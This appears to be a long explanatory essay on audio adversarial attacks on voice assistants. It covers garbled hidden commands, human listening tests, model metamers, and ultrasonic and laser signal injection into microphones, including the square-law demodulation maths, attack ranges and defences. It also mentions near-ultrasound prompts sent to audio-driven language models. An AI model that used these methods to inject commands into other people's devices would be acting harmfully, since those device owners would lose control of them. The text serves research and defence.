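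A sound isn't adversarial just because it has no original. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (2024) reports on commands assembled from short fragments of recorded speech, each running from one speech sound into the next. The tests used nine commands in each of ten male voices, and the assistant recognised the intent of 84 out of 90. Nobody had ever spoken those sentences, so they had no original. But if the joins are smooth enough for people to follow the words, the assistant has recognised the same command a person would hear.

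## Whose hearing sets the standard?

A disagreement definition compares a recogniser's answer with a listener's, which assumes that the listener has a settled answer. Listeners often don't have one when the speech is garbled. Someone who hears only static the first time may hear every word a minute later, after reading a transcript.

### Hearing a phrase after reading it

Abdullah and colleagues put samples of their hidden commands on a website and listed how they had altered each one. They withheld the text of the commands, because a visitor who knew it would immediately understand the audio.

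Psychologists study this effect, a kind of priming, with sine-wave speech. The mouth and throat strengthen certain bands of frequencies, called formants, which shift as a person talks. Researchers replace the lowest three formants of a recording with three pure tones that follow the same shifts, and discard the rest. In *Speech perception without traditional speech cues* (1981), Remez, Rubin and colleagues reported that listeners could identify a sentence from the three tones alone, although it didn't sound natural. The sentences in *Audio Visual Speech Perception Without Speech Cues* were harder to understand than that one, and people did much better when they could also see the talker's face.

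Listeners' expectations make a large difference to what they hear. According to *Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis*, people who don't know that the tones come from speech may mistake them for birdsong or aliens. Yet *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Speech Perception* reports that 16 young adults understood about 87% of the key words after very little training.

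*Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation* describes an experiment that can check whether trained listeners only imagine the words. Participants heard 90 sounds and judged which ones contained speech. Some were real sine-wave sentences, while others combined the frequencies of one sentence with the loudness of another and so had no intelligible content. Participants then heard the clear sentences and judged the sounds again. Both kinds usually seem unintelligible at first, but the real sentences typically become clear after two or three examples. Listeners who only imagined words would hear them in the mixed sounds too.

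The listener's answer, o(x), therefore depends on more than the waveform. For a hidden command, the obvious choice is the answer of someone who doesn't know the text, since attackers don't tell their victims what the command says. But if the phone replies "airplane mode is on," its owner has a strong hint about the command and may understand the same noise the next time. By this definition, the noise could then change from an adversarial example to an ordinary, intelligible command.

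Knowing the text doesn't always help. For *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) hid short phrases in music and played each of six samples three times to 25 listeners. After the first hearing, 32% to 56% of listeners, depending on the sample, said they had noticed something abnormal. One compared it to a bad Skype connection. Listeners were then told that the clip contained a voice, but none could make out the phrase. Finally, they could pick a phrase from a list of eight or say they weren't sure. About 46 of the 150 answers named a phrase, and six were right, about as many as blind guessing would produce. Sine-wave speech is a real sentence with most of the detail missing, whereas these clips seem to contain almost nothing that a person could recognise as the phrase, so what listeners report changes less when they are told what to listen for.

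### Four questions about one sound

Papers on audio attacks often say that people "don't notice" an attack. This can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Usual test | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Can people hear it? | Play one recording and ask whether it contains noise | Whether the addition is audible, but not what people take it for |
| Can people tell it from the original? | Play both versions, then repeat one and ask which it was (an ABX test) | Whether people can detect any difference, if there is an original |
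| Can people understand it? | Ask for a transcript | Whether people receive the command as words |
| Does it seem suspicious? | Ask how natural it sounds | Whether people would think something was wrong in that setting |

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, asked 18 people to identify words, rate naturalness and take an ABX test. They attacked a small recogniser that sorts one-second clips into ten command words, "unknown" and "silence". Their universal perturbations are single noises that each work on many recordings of the same word. For every class except silence, the noise peaked on average more than 40 decibels below the peak of the recording. Earlier papers had treated a gap of more than 32 decibels as acceptable.

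People could understand the words despite the noise. They gave the right answer for 94% of the clips, and nine of their 13 mistakes were on unaltered ones. But they often noticed the noise, rating only 33% of the altered clips as free of obvious artificial noise, compared with 65.5% of the unaltered ones. In the ABX test, where guessing would give 50%, they were right 97.2% of the time for quiet recordings, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones. Quiet recordings mask less of the noise, and so do the pauses around the word, which a measure based on peaks does not include.

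In the published version, Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022) doubled the number of listeners to 36 and again found the usual metrics unreliable. Vadillo told the University of the Basque Country that different kinds of audio will probably need different metrics. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) addresses this problem for music, with 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips for people to compare.

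*SirenAttack* (2019) shows the same pattern. People correctly identified 93.5% of clean clips and 92% of altered ones, and nobody heard the word the attacker intended. But 38.5% of participants found the altered clips a little noisy, and another 10.5% found them noisy. Reporting only the transcripts would leave out the noise and make the attack look undetectable.

Even closely related questions give different figures. For Qin and colleagues' recordings for simulated rooms, 83% of answers reported noise. Listeners who heard a recording and its original picked out the original 89% of the time, but only 71% of the time did they say no when asked whether the two were identical.

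Other studies have listeners rate sound quality. *Dompteur* (2021) describes a modified version of Kaldi that forces attackers to make audible changes. Listeners rated the quality of the attacks against the original audio in a MUSHRA test. A low score means that an attack sounds bad, but it doesn't show whether anyone would understand a command in it. Vadillo and Santana add that MUSHRA is mainly for medium-quality audio and that other tests exist for slight flaws.

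Whether a sound seems suspicious depends on the setting, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) studied systems that identify speakers, such as those banks use to check a caller's voice. They call a sound plausible if people trained to spot abnormal inputs think it could have come from an ordinary source, such as a noisy phone line. In their study, listeners with minimal training flagged the songs from *Devil's Whisper* as abnormal 93.7% of the time, although none of the listeners in the original study had been able to identify a command in them. The results can both be right because a song that would be normal in a living room is out of place in a call to a bank.

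Travers and colleagues argue that attackers need only plausibility, and that nobody can verify true imperceptibility because that would mean testing every combination of training, equipment, volume, ear sensitivity and background noise. Their own ability to hear the attacks changed with the volume and how hard they were concentrating.

The three definitions require different tests from this list. A similarity definition that replaces the norm with human hearing requires people to compare a sound with its original. A disagreement definition requires testing what they understand. The attacker definition, with a threat model like the voicemail attack, requires testing what they find suspicious. The results of one test can't settle the other questions, except that a change nobody can detect also can't make a recording intelligible or suspicious.

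### Which listener, and how many?

Listeners can disagree about what a recording says, but formal definitions write o(x) as if everyone would give the same answer. For example, an owner who speaks no English can't understand a plain English recording of "turn on airplane mode", so they can't object to it any more than they could to static. To exclude this case, the definition has to say that the reference listener knows the language. With garbled speech, the listener may also need to know the phrase. Carlini and colleagues' American listeners understood the garbled "call 911", but people from a country with a different emergency number might not.

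Age also matters, because people gradually lose high-frequency hearing. One change by Abdullah and colleagues hides a command under loud tones above the recogniser's frequency range. An older person who hears those tones faintly or not at all might understand the command better than a teenager. But the teenager would be more likely to hear a faint, high-pitched sound added to a song.

People also differ in how readily they notice speech. Those who hallucinate are more likely to notice it in sine-wave tones before anyone tells them it is there. *PhantomSound* (2023) describes a study in which 20 volunteers pretended to talk to a voice assistant while an attack made of meaningless speech sounds played. Some volunteers said they understood it. Researchers therefore need to ask listeners what they heard, not only whether they understood it.

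A person's answer can change with attention and repetition. The 35 participants in *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) could replay each pair of recordings for as long as they liked. This is suitable for finding the slightest audible difference, but it exaggerates what a victim would notice, as did the replays in the 2016 tests. Elsayed and colleagues, by contrast, showed people pictures only briefly, and a longer look might have weakened the effect. People also have limited time to examine a passing sound, but the result for pictures may not carry over to sound.

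One way to handle these differences is to let the majority decide, as many image studies do. For the garbled "OK Google", the majority did not understand, since only 22% of transcriptions had the right meaning. But a phone's owner may not be alone. If each of ten people in a room independently had a 22% chance of understanding, the chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

Noise in the room would affect all ten listeners, so their chances wouldn't be independent, and the true figure would probably be lower. Someone in a crowd may still notice a command that most individuals would miss. Whether the command counts as adversarial depends on whether the definition refers to a typical listener, the owner or everyone present.

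### Unrecognisable sounds that nobody tried to hide

Some disagreements remain whichever listeners one chooses. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) looked for such disagreements without trying to fool a listener or a model. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. Feather and colleagues made model metamers, which are different inputs that produce nearly the same activity inside a neural network.

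They played a network a clip of natural speech x and recorded its activity h(x) at one stage of processing. Then they took white noise and adjusted it, step by step, until they had a sound x′ with

h(x′) ≈ h(x)

The later stages receive only this stage's output, so their activity matches too, and the network produces the same word. Feature inversion does the same at the feature stage.

Twenty people listened to two-second clips and typed the word they heard in the middle, choosing from a list of 793. For both speech networks tested, they recognised far fewer metamers from late stages than from early ones, although the networks still recognised the metamers about as well as natural speech. Results were similar for images, where many late-stage metamers looked like noise.

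This procedure doesn't select for sounds that are hard to understand. Feather and colleagues started from white noise so that the search wouldn't favour any particular word. The search still routinely found unrecognisable sounds, which suggests that they aren't rare among the sounds a network treats as equal to a spoken word, and that an attacker who wants a hidden command doesn't have to look for a rare flaw.

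These metamers are adversarial examples under a disagreement definition, but not under the attacker definition, because Feather and colleagues designed them to compare networks with people. The listeners had to choose a word, so the experiment shows that they couldn't identify the word, but not that they would have called the sound "not speech".

Feather and colleagues also report that how well people recognise a network's metamers doesn't follow from how well the network resists small adversarial changes. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that training on adversarial examples made metamers more recognisable than any other strategy they tried, but didn't close the gap. A recogniser could therefore do well under a similarity definition and still accept many sounds that people can't recognise.

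Much of the gap comes from quirks of individual networks. The metamers that people found hard to recognise were usually hard for other networks too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), an image study, found that metamers made to match several networks at once were easier for people to recognise.

Networks can also fail to recognise speech that people understand, even when no attacker is involved. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (2022) reports that people can recover some heavily distorted speech that every network tested failed to recognise.

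### A listening test for adversarial sounds

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed protocol that image researchers can use to measure what people notice in unrestricted attacks, which may, for example, change a photograph's colours. Participants first take a colour-blindness test and show that they can spot obvious edits. They then rate 50 unaltered and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), along with six extra images that check whether they are paying attention.

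Let R(x) be a person's rating of an original and R(x′) the rating of an altered image. The attack counts as imperceptible if the averages, written E, are close enough:

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2. They tested six attacks on 346 people, and all six failed. The least noticeable attack averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the unaltered photographs in the same test.

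SCOOTER's statistical test assumes that the difference is larger than Δ and calls an attack imperceptible only if the ratings rule that out. This avoids a common mistake. Researchers often conclude that people can't tell two things apart because a study found no difference, when the study may have been too small to detect one. For example, Vadillo and Santana's listeners got 20 of 36 trials right for loud recordings, which is consistent with guessing. But the 95% confidence interval for their success rate ran from 38% to 72%, so they might have been able to hear the difference fairly often.

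An audio version would need to replace the colour-blindness test with a hearing test, and add a language check and some control over volume and headphones. It would also have to hide any visual display of the sound. In the listening study for *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, 25 colleagues and friends of the researchers used an audio player that displayed each recording's waveform, which might have helped them spot a change.

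SCOOTER's formal definition requires an original for every altered image, which would exclude noises built from text. Its rating test doesn't require originals, because participants see random selections of altered and unaltered images rather than matched pairs. Researchers could compare hidden commands with ordinary static in the same way. They would have to ask separately what people understood, since a listener can make out the words and still think the noise sounds like ordinary static.

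Priming is harder to deal with. SCOOTER participants know that some images are altered, but telling people that a noise may contain speech could help them hear it. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes a planned experiment that avoids priming. Participants listen for a target sound while sine-wave speech plays among sounds presented as distractions, and only afterwards say whether they noticed any words. The same design would suit tests of hidden commands, with real static included to measure how often people report words that aren't there.

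Anyone who has taken such a listening test once knows to listen for speech, so each participant can give only one or a few unprimed answers. An audio study would therefore need many more people than SCOOTER, where each participant rates 100 images and about 50 participants are enough to test an attack. If a share p of all listeners would understand a command, the chance that none of n listeners does is (1 − p)ⁿ. Yakura and Sakuma tested each sample on 25 listeners. Even if 11% of people would understand a command, there is about a 5% chance that none of 25 listeners would. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one person in 100 would understand a command would take about 300 listeners, none of whom understood it.

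## Ultrasound and laser light: is the fault in the model or the microphone?

People can't hear an ultrasonic command, so no listening test is needed. Whether the phone makes a mistake is harder to settle. By the time the signal reaches the speech recogniser, it is a recording of someone saying "turn on airplane mode", and the recogniser transcribes it correctly, even though the room was silent. A laser beam aimed at the microphone has the same result.

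Whether the transcript is wrong depends on where the recogniser's input begins. The input could be the sound or light in the air around the phone, the voltage that the microphone produces, or the digital recording made from that voltage. Choosing between them requires knowing how a microphone can turn ultrasound or laser light, which nobody can hear, into a speech signal.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

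An ideal microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the pressure on its membrane. Real ones also add a little of the signal's square. Zhang and colleagues, who made the DolphinAttack, describe this with a square-law model:

output = A·s + B·s²

Here s is the incoming signal, A is the ordinary gain, and B sets the strength of the distortion.

To send a command, the attacker takes a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency f, called the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the waveform of the spoken command, m. AM radio works the same way. The signal in the air is

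s = (1 + m)·cos(2πft)

All of its energy lies close to f, too high for people to hear. The term A·s contains the same high frequencies, so the phone's low-pass filter removes it. The squared term behaves differently. Since cos²θ = ½ + ½·cos 2θ,

B·s² = (B/2)(1 + m)² + (B/2)(1 + m)²·cos(4πft)

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency, and the filter removes that as well. Multiplying out the first part gives everything that remains:

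B/2 + B·m + B·m²/2

The constant B/2 makes no sound. B·m is the spoken command, back at its original frequencies, and B·m²/2 is a fainter by-product.

Suppose the command is a single 2 kHz tone of amplitude 0.5 on a 25 kHz carrier, so that m = 0.5·cos(2π·2000t). The air then carries 23, 25 and 27 kHz, all inaudible. After filtering, B·m is a 2 kHz tone of amplitude 0.5B. Squaring m produces a constant and a tone at twice the frequency, so B·m²/2 contributes a 4 kHz tone of amplitude 0.0625B. The microphone has therefore added a 2 kHz tone that was absent from the air, and a 4 kHz tone with one eighth of its amplitude, or 18 decibels lower.

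Speech contains many frequencies at once, and squaring produces the sum and the difference of every pair. Roy, Shen and colleagues found in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2018) that, for a real command, most of this by-product falls among the command's own frequencies, where it is too weak to spoil recognition. Some of it falls below 50 Hz, where voices have almost no energy, so a detector can look for it there.

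Zhang and colleagues tested the model on two microphones, a chip of the kind used in phones and one taken from a headphone. When they played ultrasound carrying a 2 kHz tone, both microphones produced that tone. The team measured the output before any amplifier, which showed that the microphone alone was enough to cause the effect.

They then tested speech by recording the word "Hey" on a phone twice, once played aloud and once carried by ultrasound, and comparing the spectral features of each recording with those of the original. The audible version had a distortion score of 3.1 and the ultrasonic one 7.6. Recognisers can usually process speech with a score below 8, so the ultrasonic "Hey" was only just usable.

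### Light that a microphone reports as sound

A laser attack doesn't need the squared term. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) reports that when the brightness of a laser beam varied with the waveform of a sound, a microphone's voltage followed that waveform. The effect held across the range of human hearing, and larger changes in brightness gave proportionally stronger signals. Microphone makers specify how their products respond to sound, and the team describes a gap between those specifications and the microphones' physical behavior.

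Their first explanation was that light reached the small chip that sits beside the membrane and turns the membrane's movement into a voltage. Light striking a semiconductor frees electric charges and creates a current, which the chip processes like a real signal. To test this, they opened a microphone and lit its parts one at a time. The chip responded most strongly, and an opaque coating stopped its response completely. But the microphone still produced a signal when they lit the membrane, so the chip could not be the whole explanation.

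Five years later, some of the same researchers had a fuller account. Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025), in *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals*, identify three effects that add together:

- The membrane warms up and bends, because its materials expand by different amounts.
- The warm membrane heats the air next to it, and the air expands and pushes the membrane.
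- Light that reaches the chip creates a current there.

Researchers separated these effects in eight commercial microphones by changing the colour of the light and by using a vacuum chamber, where there is no air to heat. With blue light, heated air was the main cause in seven of the eight. With infrared, the current in the chip was between 2 and 100 times as strong as the heating effects in six of the eight. The membrane absorbs most of the blue light, but more of the infrared passes through it to the chip.

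So blue light usually does produce a sound, but only inside the microphone's casing. The beam makes the air there warm and cool in time with the command, which changes the air pressure and moves the membrane. Under infrared light, most of the signal in most of these microphones does not come from changes in air pressure.

### How far the signals reach

Ultrasonic commands fade quickly with distance, partly because the amplitude of the recovered command is proportional to the square of the ultrasound's amplitude. If the ultrasound arrives at half the amplitude, the recovered command has a quarter of the amplitude, so a loss of 6 decibels in the air becomes a loss of 12 in the recording. Air also absorbs ultrasound far more than it absorbs speech.

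An attacker can't extend the range just by turning up the volume, because loudspeakers distort sound in the same way as microphones, and above a certain power this distortion makes the command audible. Roy and colleagues divided the signal among many small loudspeakers, so that the sound leaking from all of them together was too quiet to hear. That extended the range to several metres, but the attack still failed when doors and windows were closed. They leave open whether much stronger ultrasound would get through, and whether it might also become audible by distorting inside people's ears.

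Ultrasound can also travel through furniture. An attack called SurfingAttack sent commands through a table top to a phone lying on it. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which smears the command. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the command to counteract this and compared the result with SurfingAttack on six phones. Objects on the table made little difference to either attack, but they blocked ultrasound sent through the air.

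Some of these attacks work without special ultrasonic loudspeakers. NUIT, for instance, uses near-ultrasound, at the upper edge of hearing, which everyday devices can play. A 2026 paper reports that ordinary loudspeakers can also deliver long spoken prompts to audio-driven language models by near-ultrasound.

Light weakens much less with distance than sound does. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *LaserAdv* that moving the source from half a metre to 5 metres away reduced a loudspeaker's signal to 7% of its original strength, and a laser's to about 67%. But the beam has to hit the microphone, and many newer devices have several microphones and compare their signals. Shi, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays* that widening a single beam to cover several of them was not enough to wake such devices, so they aimed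 a coordinated set of beams at the microphones instead.

| Work | Signal | Devices | Distance | Success | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, DolphinAttack | Ultrasound through air | 16 models, including phones, computers, a smart speaker and a car | 2 to 175 cm, depending on the device | Every word correct at that distance | Mostly in a laboratory with office-level noise |
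| Roy and colleagues | Ultrasound through air, from many loudspeakers | Amazon Echo and two phones | About 7 m on average, 9 m at most | Half of wake words accepted at that distance | Indoors with background noise, nothing in the way |
| SurfingAttack, retested by Liu and colleagues | Ultrasound through a table | Six phones | 45 to 110 cm, depending on the material | Half of commands carried out at that distance; median wake-up rate of 74% or less | Phone lying on the table |
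| Liu and colleagues, SUAD | Ultrasound through a table | The same six phones | 113 to 158 cm, depending on the material | Half of commands carried out at that distance; median wake-up rate above 89.8% | Phone lying on the table |
| Sugawara and colleagues, Light Commands | One laser beam | 17 speakers, phones and other devices | 5 to 110 m, depending on the device | Four commands correct three times in a row | Clear view of the microphone, quiet corridor |
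| Shi and colleagues | Several laser beams | 29 models, including the iPhone 15 and the Tesla Model Y's control panel | — | Worked on all 29 models | Beams aimed at several microphones at once |

The distances are only roughly comparable, because each team counted success differently. Sugawara and colleagues, who had the strictest test, recorded a maximum of 20 metres with a Google Home Mini, where 39 of 40 commands worked. At 25 metres the device recognised 27 of 40, which would have been a success by Roy and colleagues' standard, but at 27 metres it recognised none. The 110-metre figure is a lower limit for two of the smart speakers, because the corridor ended there. Phones had a much shorter maximum range, of 5 to 10 metres. The figures for SurfingAttack come from the team that built its rival, and SurfingAttack's inventors might have got better results.

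Sugawara and colleagues used a laser in a bell tower to control a Google Home on an office window sill 75 metres away, through closed double glazing on a windy night. Noise is a bigger problem for ultrasound. An Apple Watch recognised an ultrasonic "turn on airplane mode" every time in simulated office noise, but only 80% of the time in café noise and 30% of the time in street noise.

### Changing the microphone and changing the recogniser

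If the fault lies in the microphone, replacing the microphone should make more difference than replacing the recogniser. The DolphinAttack results allow a rough test, because many of the devices ran Siri on different hardware. A command reached an iPhone 4s from 175 centimetres away but an iPhone 6s from only 4 centimetres. An iPhone 6 Plus responded to the wake phrase at 2 centimetres but never transcribed a full command. Two iPhone SEs with the same components had similar ranges, 30 and 21 centimetres. The phones ran different versions of Apple's software, which could explain some of the variation, but the differences between iPhone models are large, and Zhang and colleagues attribute them mainly to hardware.

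The recogniser also makes some difference. On one of the iPhone SEs, Siri understood commands from 30 centimetres away and Google Chrome's voice search from 16. Light Commands reports a similar difference on Facebook's Portal Mini, which can run either Amazon's assistant or Facebook's own with the same microphone. Facebook's assistant needed six times as much laser power and consistently missed the word "laser" in one of the commands.

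The recogniser that responds to these commands from further away is better at recognising faint or distorted speech, as its makers intended, and isn't making more errors. Further improvements would probably increase the range of these attacks. By contrast, a recogniser that classified sounds more as people do would have rejected the garbled noises built for Sphinx.

The machine-learning system that checks a phone owner's voice can mistake a stranger for the owner. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried 89 others, 35 of which woke it. Sugawara and colleagues trained two phones from Google and Samsung, an iPhone and an iPad to recognise a woman's voice. For each device, they found a match among the 18 English voices of an online text-to-speech service. The system could make the same mistake if someone played the synthetic voice aloud, so this error explains how the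 command got past the voice check but not why nobody heard it.

### Where does the input begin?

Let u be everything that reaches the microphone, whether sound, ultrasound or light, and let M(u) be the digital recording that results. As before, f is the recogniser and o is a human listener. For a clearly recovered ultrasonic command,

f(M(u)) = o(M(u)), but f(M(u)) ≠ o(u)

Someone who plays back the recording hears "turn on airplane mode" and agrees with the recogniser, but someone who was in the room heard nothing and disagrees. Shi and colleagues showed informally that a person can hear the injected signal in the microphone's output. They aimed a laser carrying music at a microphone connected to a loudspeaker, and the loudspeaker played the music. With a garbled command, both listeners disagree with the recogniser, because the command sounds like static in the room and in the recording.

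One could therefore play the recording to people who don't know the command and ask what they hear. If they hear the command, the recogniser has worked correctly. The result would sometimes be unclear, because ultrasonic commands arrive with some distortion. Roy and colleagues found that recovered commands were about as easy to recognise as ordinary speech, but they measured this with the speech recogniser Sphinx, which also accepts noises that people can't understand.

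Under the first interpretation, these attacks are signal injection: someone makes a sensor report something that was not present in the form the sensor is meant to detect. Most of the researchers describe their own work this way. Sugawara and colleagues call their attacks "signal injection attacks on microphones". Zhang and colleagues say that theirs targets the part of the system that captures the voice, in contrast to attacks on speech recognition algorithms, and compare it with earlier work on fooling other sensors. Roy and colleagues describe a loophole in the hardware, Shi and colleagues "command injection", and Liu and colleagues an "ultrasound injection attack".

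This reading places the fault in the microphone, where an engineer could repair it. A microphone that did not respond to ultrasound would stop the DolphinAttack without any change to the recogniser. Retraining the recogniser to transcribe more accurately would not help, because the command is the correct transcript of what the microphone records.

The second reading treats the phone as one system. Its owner cannot access the digital recording and knows only that the room was silent and the phone switched off its radios. Researchers already take this wider view when they test adversarial examples over the air. Qin and colleagues accounted for room echoes, and Carlini and colleagues for the distortion of a particular loudspeaker. If loudspeakers and echoes can be part of the system under attack, there seems little reason to exclude a microphone's distortion.

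It is hard to know where this reading should stop. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work by Kasmi and Esteves, who sent voice commands to smartphones through radio interference picked up by a headphone cable. Liu and colleagues cite an attack that uses the magnetic field of a wireless charger. Malicious software could even write "turn on airplane mode" straight into the assistant's memory. The phone would again carry out the command without the owner hearing anything, but hardly anyone would call this an adversarial example.

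Counting only signals that reach the recogniser as pressure on the membrane would fit the purpose of a microphone, which is to sense pressure, but it would separate cases for reasons that have little to do with what matters to the owner. Ultrasound would qualify. Laser light would qualify when it works by heating air, but not when it creates a current in the chip. Which of these happens often depends on the colour of the beam, according to Cyr and colleagues' measurements. A blue laser could then produce an adversarial example and an infrared one could not, although both led the same phone to carry out the same command in the same silent room.

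The first reading also has a boundary problem, because a device may make more than one recording. When Sugawara and colleagues aimed at a single microphone, the device obeyed even though its other microphones picked up no command. A person comparing the recordings would notice that a voice had reached one microphone but not another a few centimetres away. The by-product of an ultrasonic command is a similar clue. In both cases the recorded words are clear, but the system also has evidence that nobody nearby said them. Transcribing them is correct if the recogniser's task is to write down the words in a recording, but if its task is to report what people have said to the device, the correct answer is that nobody spoke.

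Voice assistants need the second of these tasks, but most recognisers perform only the first. The microphone and the assistant can then share the fault. The microphone produces a speech signal when there was no speech in the room, and the assistant acts on the text without checking whether anybody spoke.

### Optimised signals sent by light or ultrasound

In all the attacks so far, the light or ultrasound carries ordinary speech. It can also carry a change designed to fool the recogniser. *LaserAdv* describes an attack on someone who is already talking to a device. The owner says "go to school", a laser adds a signal to the recording, and the recogniser reports "go home". Ignoring noise, the recording is

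M(u) = H₁(x) + H₂(δ)

where x is the owner's speech, δ is the signal carried by the laser, H₁ is what the microphone does to sound and H₂ is what it does to light. With Light Commands, the attacker would have to drown out the owner's voice with a louder command. Here δ combines with the voice to produce the wrong transcript, so a weaker signal is enough.

Distortion disrupts an optimised δ more easily than a spoken command. LaserAdv measured a microphone that responded only about a fifth as strongly to light flickering 4,000 times a second as to light flickering 100 times a second. The attack therefore has to account for H₂ when it computes δ, much as the over-the-air attacks accounted for echoes.

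The same δ worked on more than 12,000 different spoken commands without precise timing. It turned them into the attacker's chosen command with success rates of up to 100% on DeepSpeech, 92% on Whisper and 88% on a recogniser from iFlytek. The longest attack distance was 120 metres. These are best results, so they don't show what an attacker could typically expect. The Whisper result is still notable, because the noises that Xie and colleagues made for other recognisers had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper.

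VRifle is a similar attack that sends its optimised perturbation by ultrasound. Such attacks produce adversarial examples whether the input is taken to be the sound in the room or the microphone's recording. Someone in the room hears "go to school". Someone who plays back the recording would presumably hear the same words with some noise, although that depends on how loud δ is. Either way, the recogniser's output differs from what the listener hears. The attack is also signal injection, because the microphone records something that was never audible in the room. The two terms are compatible because "signal injection" describes how the signal got into the recording, while "adversarial example" describes what the recogniser did with it.

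The titles reflect this distinction. The LaserAdv team call their work "laser adversarial attacks". Sugawara and colleagues used the same physical effect to carry plain speech, and did not call the result adversarial. In this group of papers, "adversarial" refers to signals that make the recogniser transcribe a recording wrongly.

The distance between the original and altered inputs also depends on whether the input is the sound in the room or the recording. The laser doesn't change the sound of the owner's voice in the room, so the distance there is zero. In the recording, the distance is the size of H₂(δ), which may be large. A limit of ε on the change would be meaningless without saying which of the two it applies to.

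Liu and colleagues use both terms in one paper, and they apply "adversarial" to the defence. Their protected phone continuously plays a quiet ultrasonic signal, which they call a "universal adversarial perturbation". If an inaudible command arrives, the two signals mix in the microphone, and the result is meant to make the recogniser get more than 70% of the characters wrong. The owner wants these errors, because the recogniser would otherwise correctly transcribe a command that the owner never gave. Ordinary speech is unaffected, because it has no ultrasonic carrier for the protective signal to mix with. In their tests, this blocked over 98% of inaudible attacks of three kinds, including the DolphinAttack.

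## Commands understood correctly, and errors nobody planned

A speech recognizer can correctly transcribe an unwanted command delivered without ultrasound or a laser. In April 2017, Burger King ran a television commercial in which an actor said, "Okay, Google. What is the Whopper burger?" Phones and smart speakers in viewers' homes read out the ingredients from Wikipedia. The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home* describes it as probably the first advertisement to trigger such devices on purpose.

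The recogniser identified the same words that viewers heard, so the commercial can count as an adversarial example only if the definition doesn't require the machine to get the words wrong. By contrast, ordinary television dialogue sometimes wakes a smart speaker because it sounds like the wake word. In that case the machine makes a mistake that nobody intended.

### Is an obeyed commercial an adversarial example?

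The commercial is not an adversarial example under a similarity definition, because it isn't an altered copy of anything and the transcript is correct. A disagreement definition also excludes it, since the transcript matches what listeners hear.

It is less clear whether the attacker definition covers the commercial. Burger King designed the sound to set off people's devices. Its president, José Cil, called this "a cool way to connect directly with our guests", according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*. He evidently meant no harm, but the definition requires an intention to cause a mistake, not malice. If the model is the speech recogniser, it made no mistake. If it is the whole assistant, answering a commercial could count as a mistake, and the commercial would qualify.

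That wider reading of "adversarial example" would include any deliberate command from someone without permission, even if the system recognized it correctly. It would cover a burglar who shouts "unlock the front door" through a letterbox.

Even the wider reading leaves out similar events that nobody planned, because nobody was trying to make a machine err. In January 2017, a news anchor told the story of a six-year-old girl who had used Alexa to order a $162 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies. As he spoke, several Echo speakers began ordering the same things, according to PhoneArena's 2017 report on the Burger King commercial.

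### A correct transcript from the wrong speaker

What failed in all these cases was authorisation, the decision about whether a particular person may have a particular thing done. Write t for the transcript and s for the source of the sound. An assistant that acts on text alone takes an action a(t), but the right action r(t, s) also depends on the source. Suppose the owner and a television say the same sentence, and

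r(t, owner) ≠ r(t, television)

The assistant does the same thing both times, so it must be wrong at least once. A more accurate recogniser can't help, because the transcript was already correct.

Google's response fits this account. Within a day, the commercial stopped triggering Google Home. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports that the device still answered a person who asked the same question, apparently because Google had registered the sound clip and so blocked the recording rather than the words.

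Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) report in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* that Amazon uses a similar method. On a first-generation Echo, they found a list of 50 audio fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon's own products. The company's servers hold a longer list. If someone says the wake word on live television, Amazon detects many devices waking to the same sound at once and tells them to stop. This works for broadcasts, but a recording played to a single phone would not wake many devices at once.

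The makers of smart speakers chose to let almost anyone give commands. Schönherr and colleagues explain that guests are supposed to be able to use these devices, so a voice profile personalises the answers but doesn't control whether the speaker wakes. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, considered this a basic flaw. He told Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, that "it is not simply the owner that activates the device". His group had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate such devices, but the agency declined.

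A hidden voice command depends on the same weakness but adds a recognition error to conceal the order from anyone nearby. A burglar outside an empty house doesn't need to conceal the order and could play a plain recording. Burger King didn't conceal its command either, so viewers knew at once what had happened, and some vandalised the Wikipedia page by adding cyanide to the ingredients.

### When the machine acts on what it hears

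Researchers can check a recogniser against a reference transcript, but a perfect transcript is not enough for an assistant that acts on what it hears. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes a television programme that contains a phrase resembling the wake word. The device wakes, produces a clean and complete transcript, and responds, although the transcript does not show that the user wanted no response.

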